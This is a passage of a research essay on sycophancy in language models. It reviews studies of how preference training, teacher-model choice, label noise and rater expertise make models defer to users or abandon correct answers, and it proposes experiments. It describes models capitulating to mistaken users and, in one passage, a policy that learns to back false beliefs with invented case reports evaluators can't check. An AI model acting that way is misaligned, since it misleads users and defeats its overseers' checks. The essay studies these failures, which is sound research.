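The answer can change to $x$ only if the push is at least as large as $\mathrm{gap}_0$. Suppose the right answer starts with a lead of 1 in one model, and a suggestion pushes it by 2. The lead becomes −1, so the answer changes. In a second model the lead starts at 5, and the same suggestion pushes it by 4. The lead shrinks to 1, so the model keeps its answer and looks more robust, although the suggestion moved it twice as far. Considering only the two options, its probability for the right one falls from 99% to 73%.

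Yao and colleagues tested 13 checkpoints from five families of 7- and 8-billion-parameter models. Training after the base stage multiplied the typical lead by between 2 and 20, while accuracy mostly changed by only a few points. When a suggestion appeared alongside the question, the later checkpoints changed their answers less often than the base models did, even though the suggestion pushed them at least as hard. A developer who looked only at the rate of changed answers would think training had reduced sycophancy.

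In *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026) separated the same two quantities in 56 open models under 13 kinds of social pressure. They also found that instruction tuning, their term for everything after pretraining, mainly increases the lead. Its effect on changed answers depended on model size. Large tuned models were usually more robust than their base versions, but small ones could be less robust.

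This is a serious confound for experiments on Goodhart failure. A treatment such as cleaner ratings could make a model more certain of its answers and so lower the answer-change rate without making the model less responsive to flattery. Yao and colleagues control for this by sorting the questions into five groups by the size of the lead and comparing models at equal leads. The method requires access to the model's probabilities and works best when there are only a few possible answers.

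### Claims in the prompt and objections in conversation

With the lead held equal, Yao and colleagues found two behaviors that arise at different stages of training. One is deference to a claim that appears alongside the question, such as "I think the answer is B." Every base model already showed it, and the order in which base models favored sources was much the same as in the released models trained from them. In ten comparisons between suggestions, such as a professor's statement against an unreliable stranger's, base and released models deferred more to the same suggestion in 196 of 200 cases.

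Part of this deference is not social, because a sentence that only mentions an option, such as "One of the listed options is B," had between half and all of the effect of a professor's endorsement. In base models, the user's opinion added only about one unit of log-odds to the effect of a bare mention. In the final versions of OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, it added between two and four units, so training after the base stage can strengthen deference that began in pretraining.

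The other behavior is capitulation, in which the model drops its answer when the user objects. In this test, the user said the answer seemed wrong but gave no reason or alternative. The three base models that could be tested mostly kept their answers. Released models gave up more than half of the answers they held loosely and between 6% and 52% of those they held most firmly. Capitulation was already present after SFT. DPO then reduced it in Tülu 3, but in OLMo 2 it grew at every stage.

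Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, also found a large change at SFT. In OLMo 2, misleading cues overturned 5.3% of correct answers in the base model and 57.7% after SFT. But these cues came with the question, and in that setting Yao and colleagues found that base models changed their answers more often than later checkpoints did. Differences in how firmly models hold their answers can't reconcile the two results, because base models hold theirs less firmly and should change them more. Gupta and colleagues pooled seven kinds of cue, including wrongly worked examples and a fabricated earlier answer, only one of which was a user's suggestion. This mix of cues may explain some of the conflict, which remains unresolved.

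Qwen2.5 was the only base model that Gupta and colleagues found easy to mislead. Its developers had used earlier chat models to filter its pretraining data and write some of it. The comparison can't show that this caused the behavior, but the use of chat models is a reason not to assume that every base model is unaffected by preference training.

In a much larger study, *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) found capitulation earlier in training. They followed 741 checkpoints of 30 models, and most of the models already yielded to pressure before SFT. In OLMo 3, yielding to an opposing opinion more than doubled within 2,000 training steps when instruction data was added late in pretraining. Huang and Cai wrote the model's first answer themselves, once for each possible verdict on a question, so some of the yielding they counted corrected a mistake. A base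 model may also yield more readily when the first answer isn't its own.

They found that the average amount of yielding, measured as flip probability, typically changed by only 0.11 in either direction between the base and final models, but the questions on which a model yielded changed a lot. They tried to predict these questions for the final OLMo 3 Instruct model, after allowing for answers that it dropped without pressure. Using the SFT checkpoint to predict them removed 53% of the remaining error, and using the DPO checkpoint removed 92%. Preference training can thus change which questions a model is sycophantic on while leaving the average nearly the same. An experiment that changes the ratings should therefore compare models question by question, especially if it is meant to find replies that exploit one evaluator's weaknesses.

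### How neutral pairs pass on sycophancy

Preference training can raise sycophancy without raters who like agreement, and the clearest case is OLMo 3. Blank and colleagues tested it on 1,000 factual questions that all 49 models in their study answered correctly. They objected to its answers in 11 ways, from "Are you sure?" to a demand that the model correct itself, and never named another answer. OLMo 3 abandoned its correct answer 12.5% of the time after SFT and 31.6% after DPO.

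The preference data contained almost nothing like this situation. Only 4% of the pairs were conversations with several turns, and a search found only 11 in which the user corrected a fact. None of those showed the model giving in to a mistaken user. A language model that graded all the pairs found about equal agreement in chosen and rejected replies. When exactly one reply in a pair endorsed a user's false premise, it was the chosen reply only 10.6% of the time, so if anything the labels rewarded correction.

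The explanation that Blank and colleagues propose concerns who wrote the replies. In the half of the data that no one judged, Qwen3-32B wrote every chosen reply and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote every rejected one. DPO acts as if each reply had the reward

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)},$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the policy in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model and $\beta$ sets the strength of the update. If model $C$ writes all the chosen replies and model $R$ all the rejected ones, the reward that best fits the labels is $\log(p_C(y\mid x)/p_R(y\mid x))$. It is high for any reply that $C$ would be more likely to give than $R$. On ordinary prompts, such replies are mostly better ones. But the larger Qwen model gave in to objections 13.6% of the time and the smaller one 0.6%. If the policy extends the same reward to a user's objection,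 giving in earns about $\log(13.6/0.6)=3.1$, while standing firm earns about −0.1. The policy learns to be more like $C$ and less like $R$, including in situations that the data never covered.

To test this, Blank and colleagues trained 15 models on the same prompts but with replies from different pairs of teachers. The log ratio of the two teachers' rates of giving in accounted for 76% of the variation among the trained models. With the original Qwen pair, the trained model gave in more than a third of the time. When they swapped the labels to make the small model's replies the chosen ones, the rate dropped to 0.6%.

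Teacher size is a possible confound because the larger Qwen model is both more capable and more sycophantic. Two other pairs of teachers help to separate these traits. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 gives in more often than the 32-billion version, and choosing the smaller model's replies raised the trained model's rate to 17.9%, as the proposed explanation predicts. But Qwen3-14B gives in slightly less often than Qwen3-4B, and choosing the 14B model's replies still raised the rate to 24.5%. The teachers' sycophancy therefore predicts much of the result, but something else associated with a more capable teacher probably contributes.

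Blank and colleagues also fine-tuned the SFT checkpoint on the chosen replies alone. The rate rose from 12.5% to 21.3%, a little under half of DPO's increase. So imitating the chosen replies was enough to pass on some sycophancy, and the contrast with the rejected replies seems to have added the rest. The comparison isn't exact, because the fine-tuning used a learning rate five times higher than DPO's. Six other training methods that contrast good and bad replies raised the rate at least as much as DPO did.

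The effect came from many examples rather than a few bad ones. Removing the 60,000 pairs that a detection method identified as most responsible didn't reduce sycophancy, and training on 75,000 randomly chosen pairs produced about as much of it as training on the full dataset, so a developer can't easily fix the problem by reading through the data and deleting flattery.

Preference training increased sycophancy in this case, but raters who reward agreement can't be the reason. The closest Goodhart explanation is causal. Replies from larger models are usually better, so coming from a larger model served as the proxy for quality, and training on that proxy also made the model more willing to give in. An experiment on raters could accidentally produce the same effect if better models wrote most of the replies that the raters preferred. Having the same model write both replies in every pair should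 prevent this, because $p_C$ and $p_R$ are then equal and the logarithm of their ratio is zero.

### Why results differ for the same checkpoints

Yang and colleagues concluded that preference training plays a secondary role, while Blank and colleagues found that it more than doubled sycophancy in OLMo 3. Both groups tested the same OLMo 3 checkpoints, so the difference must come from the tests. Every objection in SycEval names a specific wrong answer. For their main results, Blank and colleagues used objections that name no answer, but they also tried six that do. The table shows how often each model gave up a correct answer before and after DPO.

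| Test | OLMo 3, SFT to DPO | Tülu 3, SFT to DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Names a wrong answer (Yang and colleagues) | 60.5% to 63.8% | 50.9% to 45.1% |
| Names a wrong answer (Blank and colleagues) | 97.5% to 96.7% | 71.4% to 61.2% |
| Names no answer (Blank and colleagues) | 12.5% to 31.6% | 11.4% to 7.0% |

When the objection named an answer, OLMo 3 gave in almost every time after SFT, which left no room for DPO to raise the rate. The large increase appears only with objections that name no answer. This probably explains much of the conflict, but SycEval's rate was 60.5%, which left ample room for an increase. SycEval also puts half of its misleading claims before the question instead of after the model's answer, so its score combines deference with capitulation. A change in one can be diluted or canceled by the other.

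All the tests show that DPO reduced capitulation in Tülu 3, as Yao and colleagues also found. The opposite results for the two families seem to depend on which models wrote the replies in the preference data. Blank and colleagues kept Tülu 3's SFT checkpoint and its preference prompts, but replaced the replies with ones from the large and small Qwen models. The measured effect of DPO on these pairs depended on the kind of objection: the rate at which the model gave in rose from 11.4% to 27.0% when the objection named no answer, but fell from 71.4% to 59.7% when it named a wrong one.

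## Varying random error in the ratings

When preference training makes a model more sycophantic, random error in the ratings is one possible cause. Experimenters can't easily remove error from existing ratings, but they can add more. They swap the chosen and rejected replies in a randomly selected share $p$ of the comparisons and train a new reward model on the altered data. They then optimize a policy against that reward model and count how often the policy endorses false beliefs, using gold labels that the swaps did not change. Repeating this for several values of $p$ shows how sycophancy changes with the amount of added error, and it requires no new ratings.

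If random error causes sycophancy, a larger dose should presumably cause more of it. In the ideal case it does not.

### What a random flip does to a preference

Suppose raters prefer the agreeing reply to the correcting one with probability $P$. After the flips, the agreeing reply wins if it won originally and kept its label, or if it lost and the experimenter swapped the label. Its new chance of winning is

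$$P'=P(1-p)+(1-P)p=P(1-2p)+p.$$

With $P=0.60$ and $p=0.25$, the result is 0.55, and the log-odds fall from 0.41 to 0.20. Subtracting one half from both sides gives

$$P'-\tfrac12=(1-2p)\left(P-\tfrac12\right),$$

so the lean shrinks by the factor $1-2p$ and keeps its direction as long as $p$ is below one half. Random flips weaken a lean toward agreement. They can't create one where raters are evenly split, or reverse one where raters prefer the correction.

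Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, use the same formula and invert it. If $d$ is the score difference that best fits the flipped labels and $a=p/(1-p)$, the original difference is

$$\log\frac{e^{d}-a}{1-a\,e^{d}}.$$

Putting in $d=0.20$ and $a=1/3$ gives back 0.41. Wang and colleagues build this correction into the reward model's training loss. Since nobody knows the error rate in real ratings, they treat $a$ as a setting to tune. This is risky when raters share a bias. If raters really prefer a falsehood 60% of the time, and a developer wrongly assumes that a quarter of the labels are random flips, the correction puts the original preference at 70% and strengthens the bias.

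Flips shrink strong preferences more than mild ones. At $p=0.25$, a 60% preference keeps about half of its log-odds, but a 99% preference keeps less than a quarter (4.60 becomes 1.07). This allows an exception to the rule that flips can't reverse a lean, because weak optimization follows the average log-odds that Shapira and colleagues derived. In the earlier example, where one agreeing reply in ten almost always loses, that average was −0.09. Flipping a quarter of the labels raises it to +0.07, so weak optimization would increase agreement. No single preference has changed direction, but the raters' strong dislike of the worst reply now counts for less in the average.

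### Comparing runs at equal KL divergence

Smaller score differences also weaken the optimization. Suppose a starting model agrees with a false belief 30% of the time and is trained with a KL penalty of $\lambda=1/3$. If agreeing replies score 0.41 points higher, the trained policy agrees 59% of the time. Flipping 25% of the ratings shrinks the score difference to 0.20 points, and the same penalty then yields 44% agreement. Agreement is lower because the policy has moved less from the starting model, and lowering $\lambda$ to about 0.165 brings it back to 59%. An experimenter who kept $\lambda$ fixed would wrongly conclude that noisy ratings reduce sycophancy.

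Runs with different amounts of noise should therefore be compared at equal KL divergence. Only agreement affects the score in this example, so two policies that have moved equally far toward agreement have the same agreement rate whatever the value of $p$. Ideally, a plot of agreement rate against $p$ at equal KL divergence would be flat.

Best-of-N makes it easy to compare policies at equal KL divergence, because the divergence depends on N and not on the reward model. It also uses only the order of the scores, which flipping labels doesn't change in this example. With reinforcement learning, the experimenter has to save checkpoints during each run and compare those with equal divergence. DPO doesn't fix the divergence in advance either. Flipped labels shrink the reward implicit in the policy, so at a fixed $\beta$, a policy trained on noisier labels should stay closer to its starting point.

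### What limited data changes

A real reward model learns from a finite sample, and randomly flipping votes makes that sample less reliable. Suppose 100 raters compare an agreeing reply with a correcting one, and each has a 40% chance of preferring agreement. Agreement wins a majority by chance about 2% of the time. If the experimenter flips each vote with probability 0.25, that rises to about 13.5%. A reward model trained on such a sample may favor agreement even though each rater is more likely to prefer the correction.

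The opposite mistake also becomes more common where raters prefer agreement. Across many reward models, these random errors should move the agreement rate toward its starting level but not past it. Each value of $p$ therefore needs several reward models, each trained on a different random set of flips.

In close comparisons, flipping a fraction $p$ of the labels reduces the lean by the factor $1-2p$ while the sampling error stays about the same. As a result, $n$ comparisons with flips carry roughly as much information as $(1-2p)^2 n$ clean ones. By this estimate, 10,000 comparisons are worth about 2,500 clean ones with 25% flips and about 900 with 35% flips. A useful control for the 25% case would be to train another reward model on 2,500 unflipped comparisons. If it produces an equally sycophantic policy, the noise only reduced the effective amount of data.

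Large reward models can also memorize individual wrong labels. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) show in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* that the usual training loss is a weighted sum of the loss on correct labels and the loss on wrong ones, so a model can lower it by fitting the errors. They also argue that real error rates vary by item and are higher for complex or ambiguous prompts. Flipping every label with the same probability imitates neither this variation nor the errors that raters share.

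*Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) cautions that the data contain errors even before any labels are flipped. Pan and colleagues ran an automatic tool on public datasets, and it flagged as suspicious 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF, a set of human comparisons released by Anthropic, and 6% of those in UltraFeedback, which a language model labeled. Some of the flagged labels may be honest minority opinions. But when *RLTHF* (2025) reversed the 25% of HH-RLHF labels that a model disputed, DPO on the altered data produced a better policy, so many of those labels were probably wrong.

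If a share $q$ of the labels is already flipped at random, randomly flipping a share $p$ of all the labels brings the total to $q+p-2qp$. For example, if a quarter are already flipped, flipping another random quarter brings the total to 37.5%. An experimenter who wants a condition with no random error needs a simulated labeler.

### Experiments with flipped labels

Researchers have run the first steps of this design many times, usually to study the general quality of replies. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) built 13 simulated raters by prompting language models in different ways. They trained reward models with 0, 17.5, 25 and 35% of the labels flipped and used them to select replies by best-of-N. They then measured the win rate, which is how often the simulated raters, now without flips, preferred the selected reply to one from an older OpenAI model. Only when at least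 25% of the labels were flipped did the win rate rise with N and then fall, a pattern called overoptimization.

In the ideal case, flipping labels at random doesn't change which of two replies scores higher, so the decline probably comes from the limited training data, about 10,000 comparisons. The result shows that unbiased error can make strong selection harmful, although Gao, Schulman and Hilton had already found overoptimization with noiseless labels. We can learn little about truth from it, because the simulated raters judged overall appeal and preferred the longer reply 64% of the time.

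Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared 0 and 25% label flips, using a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. They trained five proxy reward models on the same labels with different random seeds. Under best-of-N, averaging the five scores prevented overoptimization with clean labels but not with noisy ones. Taking the lowest score, or penalizing disagreement among the five, prevented it in both cases. Using an ensemble instead of a single reward model improved the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. Noise seems to increase error that differs from one reward model to the next. A bias that raters share would appear in all five models, so no way of combining their scores would remove it.

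In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) tested error rates from 5% to 50% with DPO on summarization and dialogue. Below 30%, raising the error rate by ten points lowered the win rate against the starting model by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Errors concentrated on close comparisons did about as much harm as uniform flips at the same overall rate.

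The main comparison kept $\beta$ at 0.5, so the policies trained on noisier ratings probably moved less from their starting model. An unchanged policy wins about half the time against that model, so weaker optimization may explain part of the fall in win rate. Gao, Alon and Metzler found that a stronger KL penalty didn't offset the effect of noise, which makes sense if noise had already weakened the optimization.

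Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, directly observed score differences shrinking under label noise. They trained four kinds of reward model on four datasets with 30% of the labels flipped. The models kept between 79% and 95% of their peak accuracy at picking the preferred reply, but their predicted probabilities clustered closer to 0.5. Accuracy depends only on which reply scores higher, so it can stay nearly constant while the score differences become much smaller. Shen and colleagues did not train policies on these rewards.

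In more recent experiments, the damage depends heavily on the dataset. Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Two Minds Better Than One*, trained 3-billion-parameter reward models with 0, 20 and 40% of labels flipped and tested them on RewardBench, a standard set of comparisons. With Skywork-Reward, a carefully filtered training set, accuracy fell from 83.9% to 69.4% and then to 60.6%. With HH-RLHF, it fell only from 66.5% to 64.4%. Flips may have done less damage with HH-RLHF because its labels were noisier to begin with.

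In the same work, flipping 20% of the labels lowered a DPO policy's helpfulness score, as judged by GPT-4, from 86.0% to 83.5%. To counter such noise, Zhang and colleagues have two reward models filter each other's data by discarding pairs with a high loss. Like Wang and colleagues' correction, this filter could strengthen a shared bias. If most raters prefer a falsehood, the votes for the truth have a high loss, so the filter discards them.

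*Learning Where It Matters* (Cho, Kim and Kim, 2026) compared flipping the labels of random HH-RLHF pairs with flipping those of pairs chosen by length, which made the labels favor shorter replies. The table shows how often a DPO-trained model ranked test pairs correctly.

| Share flipped | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random flips | 63.3% | 62.3% | 62.9% | 58.5% | 57.0% |
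| Flips toward shorter replies | 63.3% | 51.7% | 54.3% | 54.3% | 52.0% |

Flipping 10% of the labels in one direction did more harm than flipping 40% at random. The low value at 10% is odd, since 20% and 30% did less damage, and some of the variation may be chance. The difference between the rows is still large, and it is consistent with the derivation, because random flips partly cancel while the model learns a new preference from flips in one direction.

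None of these experiments measured sycophancy. Their outcomes were win rates, gold scores and accuracy on general comparisons, and a policy can become more sycophantic while all three improve. The most similar experiment on sycophancy is a small simulation in *Epistemic Traps* (2026), in which the user always holds a false belief and an agent chooses whether to agree or correct it. Agreement earns a reward with probability $p_S$ and correction with probability $p_H$, and the simulation varies both over a grid. Random flips of the reward would move any point on that grid toward the center, where both probabilities are one half, without changing which probability is larger. But the simulation has no comparisons to flip and no reward model that could learn errors from them. Apparently no one has run the full flipping experiment on sycophancy.

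### Three ways to flip the labels

The missing experiment should have three arms, because the same number of flipped ratings can have different effects depending on which pairs are flipped. In the first arm, the experimenter flips ratings at random across all pairs. In the second, the experimenter flips ratings at random only among pairs in which one reply agrees with a false belief and the other corrects it. In the third, the experimenter flips the same number of these pairs, but only ones in which the correction was rated higher, so every flip favors agreement.

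Agree-versus-correct pairs are of interest because of Shapira and colleagues' theory. In it, only these pairs can change the score of agreeing replies relative to correcting ones, given unlimited data and a flexible reward model. A real reward model uses the same weights for every prompt, so flips in other pairs could also change this relative score. Comparing the first two arms would show how much they do.

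With a simulated labeler, the experimenter can set the raters' preference in advance. The table gives predictions for two labelers, one that prefers the agreeing reply 40% of the time and one that prefers it 60%. The flips affect a quarter of the agree-versus-correct pairs in every arm. All outcomes are for policies at equal KL divergence. The "starting rate" is how often the policy agrees with false beliefs before optimization.

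| Labeler's preference for agreement | Random flips in all pairs | Random flips in agree-versus-correct pairs only | Flips toward agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Becomes 45%; sycophancy changes little | Becomes 45%; sycophancy rises toward the starting rate | Becomes 65%; sycophancy rises above the starting rate |
| 60% | Becomes 55%; sycophancy changes little | Becomes 55%; sycophancy falls toward the starting rate | Becomes 85%; sycophancy rises further |

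The first two arms differ because they are compared at equal KL divergence. Flips in all pairs shrink every score difference, which stronger optimization roughly offsets. When the flips affect only agree-versus-correct pairs, clarity, tone and other qualities keep their full influence on the score, so a policy at the same KL divergence changes more in those qualities and less in how often it agrees. With limited data, the first arm's results should shift in the same direction as the second's.

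The most informative result would be sycophancy rising above its starting rate under random flips with the 40% labeler. Equal random errors can't cause that rise on average, so it would suggest that agreeing replies have more variable scores, perhaps because the training data contain few of them. If sycophancy stays at or below its starting rate across many draws of the flips, random error is a poor explanation for sycophancy.

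The arm with flips toward agreement also checks whether the experiment can detect a change in sycophancy. If even these flips leave sycophancy unchanged, flat results in the other arms mean little. One likely reason for a flat result is that the starting model is already sycophantic, since Yang and colleagues found most of the behavior in place before preference training. The experimenter should choose a checkpoint from which sycophancy can both rise and fall.

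Ordinary preference data contain few corrections of false beliefs, so the experimenter has to add such pairs. The same model should write both replies in a pair, so that they don't also differ by which model wrote them. It would be sensible to measure the reward models before training any policy, as Shapira and colleagues did for public reward models by scoring 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each prompt. This measurement would show whether the flips changed the reward, separately from whether optimization exploited the change.

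Human ratings would make a harder test than simulated ones because their bias toward agreement is probably small. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three public datasets and found that preferred replies were only somewhat more validating on average, with many ties. The largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. If raters choose the agreeing reply 52% of the time on false-belief prompts, an experimenter needs about 2,500 comparisons to distinguish that from an even split. Randomly flipping 25% of the ratings lowers the rate to 51%, and the same test then needs about 10,000 comparisons.

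## Varying who gives the ratings

Random flips weaken a preference without changing what raters know or like. To change a bias that raters share, an experimenter has to recruit different raters or change the conditions the same raters work under. The change that helps depends on whether the raters share the user's misconception or just like supportive replies.

### Why more ratings leave some errors in place

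Suppose each rating contains an error $b$ that all raters share and an individual error with variance $s^2$, independent across raters. The average of $n$ ratings then has a mean squared error of

$$b^2+\frac{s^2}{n}.$$

With $b=0.5$ and $s^2=1$, the typical error is about 1.12 for a single rating and 0.51 for the average of a hundred, and averaging more ratings cannot bring it below 0.5.

A simple model shows what the shared error consists of in the case of sycophancy. Raters choose between a reply that agrees with a false belief and one that corrects it. Let $k$ be the share of raters who recognize the belief as false, and $a$ the chance that such a rater picks the agreeing reply anyway. Let $g$ be the chance that a rater who doesn't recognize the falsehood picks it. The agreeing reply wins with probability

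$$P=ka+(1-k)g.$$

With $k=0.3$, $a=0.1$ and $g=0.7$, raters pick the agreeing reply 52% of the time. Raising $k$ to 0.8 cuts this to 22%. But if raters who know better still pick the agreeing reply 60% of the time because it seems kinder ($a=0.6$), the same increase in $k$ lowers the overall rate only from 67% to 62%.

Expertise, extra time and permission to look things up all raise $k$. The rater's role mostly affects $a$, since the person who wrote the message may want support more than a stranger does. Instructions can affect both $a$ and $k$ by telling raters to put accuracy first and prompting them to check.

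The wording of a reply matters most when raters can't tell whether it is true. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had language models answer requests in an authoritative or a cautious tone, using instructions that the raters didn't see. Crowdworkers marked factual errors, and the researchers carefully checked a subset of the answers. The crowdworkers missed errors overall, and missed more in authoritative answers. They also reported more errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer in the cautious answers. Because these differences are between averages over many crowdworkers, they reflect errors that the crowdworkers share.

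Non-experts can judge truth fairly well when that is their task. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) reports that crowdworkers' verdicts on the truthfulness of public statements often matched those of expert fact-checkers, and that combining several verdicts improved them further. When people rate a chatbot, they weigh accuracy against everything else they notice. Hosking and colleagues found that a factual error lowered a reply's overall quality score much less than a refusal to answer did. Experts and crowdworkers may therefore differ partly in how much attention they pay to accuracy, and better instructions could reduce that difference without new raters. Instructions also matter for automated judges, as *From Preference Data to Personalization* found by changing only a judge's written rubric.

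### What should change when experts take over

An overall rate of sycophancy hides the most useful evidence about rater expertise, so the experimenter should sort false beliefs by who can recognize them: nearly everyone, only experts, or neither experts nor the crowd in the time available. The table shows how a policy trained on expert ratings should differ from one trained on crowd ratings with the same KL penalty $\lambda$.

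| Explanation | Nearly everyone can recognize the falsehood | Only experts can | Neither group can |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random rater error | Small fall | Falls | Little change |
| Shared ignorance | Little change | Falls | Little change |
| Raters like support, reward model mistakes agreement for accuracy (causal), or replies leave the rated range (extremal) | Little change | Little change | Little change |
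| Training selects for rater errors, or the model uses information about raters (adversarial) | Little change | Falls | Persists or rises |

Random error and shared ignorance predict nearly the same pattern, so an experiment that only swaps the raters can't separate them.

The adversarial shift toward errors that experts also miss could be hard to notice. For example, a policy might stop endorsing a bad medical theory outright and start supporting it with invented case reports that a doctor has no time to look up. A rise in such errors is evidence of this shift only if the runs use the same $\lambda$. At equal KL divergence, a policy that no longer gains from one kind of agreement has to change in other ways, and it may agree more often with claims that nobody can check. Such agreement could also fall, because a habit of correcting users may spread from errors that experts recognize to errors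 that they miss.

The three groups of beliefs may also shift during training. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), human evaluators' error rate on one question-answering task rose from 43% to 59% after RLHF. The experimenter should therefore test what raters recognize in the trained policy's replies as well as in the original ones.

*Style Over Substance* (Wu and Aji, 2023) compared crowd and expert judgments of factual errors. GPT-4 wrote twelve kinds of answer, some correct and some deliberately flawed, to each of 40 general questions, and crowdworkers and experts compared the answers in pairs. The paper converted their choices into Elo ratings, in which the gap between two ratings implies an expected win rate. Crowdworkers rated correct answers 66 points above answers with several major factual errors, which implies that the correct answer would win about 59% of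 the time. Among experts the gap was 270 points, which implies a win rate of about 83%.

When the other answer contained only one minor error, such as an invented name or a wrong number, the correct answer's expected win rate was about 52% among crowdworkers and 54% among experts. Training a policy on these experts' ratings would discourage gross falsehoods but give it almost no incentive to get small details right.

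Crowdworkers also rated long answers with several major errors above short correct ones, while experts did the reverse. If corrections are shorter than agreeing replies, an experiment will partly measure the raters' preference for length. Even when crowdworkers were asked to judge accuracy separately, short correct answers scored only slightly higher (963) than short answers with several major errors (955). This suggests that telling crowdworkers to pay attention to accuracy isn't enough.

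The 20 experts in this comparison had at least a master's degree but were not specialists in the subjects of the questions. They judged only 200 pairs, while the crowd judged 5,280. No question contained a user's mistaken belief, so the ratings measure how well people notice errors but not how much they want to support a user.

### Crowdworkers and mistaken users

Sharma and colleagues produced the best-known evidence on sycophancy from human raters by analyzing existing ratings and collecting new ones. The existing ratings covered 15,000 pairs of replies from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. GPT-4 compared the replies in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and whether a reply matched the user's beliefs, and a statistical model predicted the rater's choice from these features. This model was right 71.3% of the time, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained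 on the same data.

Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of a rater's choice. The effects were small, with no feature changing a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and raters also favored truthful replies. The analysis can't show that agreement itself made raters prefer a reply, because agreeing replies may have had other attractive qualities that GPT-4 didn't label. It also pools all the raters, so it can't show whether better-informed people would have chosen differently.

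For the new ratings, five crowdworkers judged a pair of replies for each of the 266 misconceptions, giving 1,330 judgments. They saw only the user's message and the two replies, and were told not to look anything up. To make the false reply convincing, Sharma and colleagues had a model write 4,096 deceptive arguments and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. In terms of the model above, the ban on checking kept $k$ low and the selected arguments made $g$ high. The raters had not written the messages, so they had little personal reason to want support.

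Ignorance would explain why these crowdworkers did worse on harder misconceptions, whereas a general preference for supportive replies would have reduced votes for the truth on easy and hard items alike. The evidence for ignorance is only moderate, because difficulty was based on how likely Claude 2 rated a misconception to be true. Harder misconceptions may also have had better arguments in their favor. A direct test would be to show the same pairs to new crowdworkers and give a random half of them a search engine and more time.

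### Why comparisons between datasets are not experiments

*From Preference Data to Personalization*, a later paper by researchers at Meta, compared three sets of ratings from different kinds of people. A language model scored how strongly each reply validated the user in 41,783 examples that contained a claim. The gap in the table is the share of comparisons in which the preferred reply was more validating minus the share in which it was less validating. The last column covers only invalid moral or interpersonal claims, where agreement is usually a mistake.

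| Dataset | Raters | More validating | Equal | Less validating | Gap (points) | Gap on invalid moral or interpersonal claims (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers judging as if the requests were their own | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Members of the public using an open website | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Paid annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | −2.3 |

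Nobody assigned raters to datasets at random, and the datasets differ in much more than their raters, so we can't conclude that ordinary users reward bad moral judgment and that trained annotators don't.

In Chatbot Arena, the two replies usually came from different models. If the better model is also more agreeable, voters can favor agreement by favoring quality. Similarly, OLMo 3 became more sycophantic by learning from a stronger model's replies. For Community Alignment, by contrast, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes prompting one model to write several replies at once that express diverse values. Annotators chose among four replies, and the Meta researchers later split these choices into pairs.

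Community Alignment's gap is smaller partly because a high share of its comparisons are ties. Without ties, raters preferred the more validating reply in about 59% of comparisons in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and in about 52% in Community Alignment. Ties therefore explain all of the difference between HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, but only part of the difference between those two and Community Alignment.

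The working conditions and topics also differed. Community Alignment's annotators earned between $28 and $90 an hour, were trained and had to pass attention tests, and two-thirds of their comparisons were in languages other than English. The invalid moral claims may also differ between datasets. From low to high stakes for the user, the gap rose from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF, and a single, stable preference for agreement among raters would not produce both changes.

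An experimenter could separate these influences by having all three kinds of raters judge the same pairs, drawn from all three datasets. If the gap depends on the pairs rather than on who judges them, the prompts and replies explain the contrast. If it changes with the raters and their instructions, the contrast is evidence of rater bias. Either result would describe only the ratings, since the Meta researchers trained no model on these data.

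### When raters judge replies to their own messages

Chatbot Arena's voters usually judge replies to questions they wrote themselves. Shapira and colleagues call this author-coupled labeling and conjecture that it produces more sycophantic reward models and policies than ratings from independent people do. They reason that raters favor replies that match their own beliefs, and that the author of a mistaken message usually holds the mistaken belief.

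The effect could be large even if independent raters have the same tastes as the people who write the messages. Suppose 30% of people hold a certain misconception. People who hold it choose the reply that agrees with it 80% of the time, and everyone else chooses that reply 20% of the time. Independent raters then choose agreement in $0.3\times0.8+0.7\times0.2=38\%$ of comparisons, so the reward model learns to favor the correction. If the only raters are the people who wrote the mistaken messages, they choose agreement 80% of the time and the reward model learns to favor agreement. Independent raters help much less when the misconception is common. If 90% of people hold it, independent raters choose agreement 74% of the time.

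Shapira and colleagues did not test the conjecture, and apparently nobody else has. A good test has to separate writing a message from believing it, because people usually believe what they write. The experimenter could use a quiz to find false claims that each participant believes and other false claims that the participant rejects. Each participant would write one message defending a claim they believe and another defending a claim they reject. The same model would then write two replies to each message, one agreeing with the claim and one correcting it. The message's writer would compare the two replies, and so would two strangers, one who believes the claim and one who rejects it.

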